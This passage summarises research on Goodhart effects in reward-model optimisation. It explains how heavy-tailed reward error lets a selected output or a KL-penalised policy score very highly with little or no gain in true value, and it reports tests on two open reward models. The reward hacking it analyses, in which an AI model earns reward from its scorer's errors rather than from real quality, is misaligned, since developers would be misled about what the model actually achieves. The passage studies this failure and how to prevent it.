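All these gains from selection assume that the score used to choose the best attempt is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied scores that are the sum of true value and an error. If the two are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of a million attempts has a true value about 3.4 standard deviations above average. If the error instead follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2, the highest score is around 1,000, almost all of it error, and that attempt's true value is about average. Developers often train language models to maximise a learned reward while penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty doesn't solve the problem when the error is heavy-tailed. A model that very rarely produces outputs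 with enormous errors can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence and no more true value than it started with. Rare extreme outcomes cause a similar problem for the least-disturbance measure of optimisation. If true value has no upper limit, and value and error are independent and thin-tailed, relaxing the penalty instead raises true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, and the rewards looked approximately normal on most of the text. One model's results on random text were ambiguous, and a deliberate search for high-reward text found only small gains on extremely improbable outputs. This suggests that the two models' errors are thin-tailed but doesn't prove it, because the tests measured total reward rather than error. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that error and value are independent in practice, and they warn that future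 reward models could have heavier tails. Developers can prevent this particular failure by choosing a bounded reward, which can't have a heavy tail.
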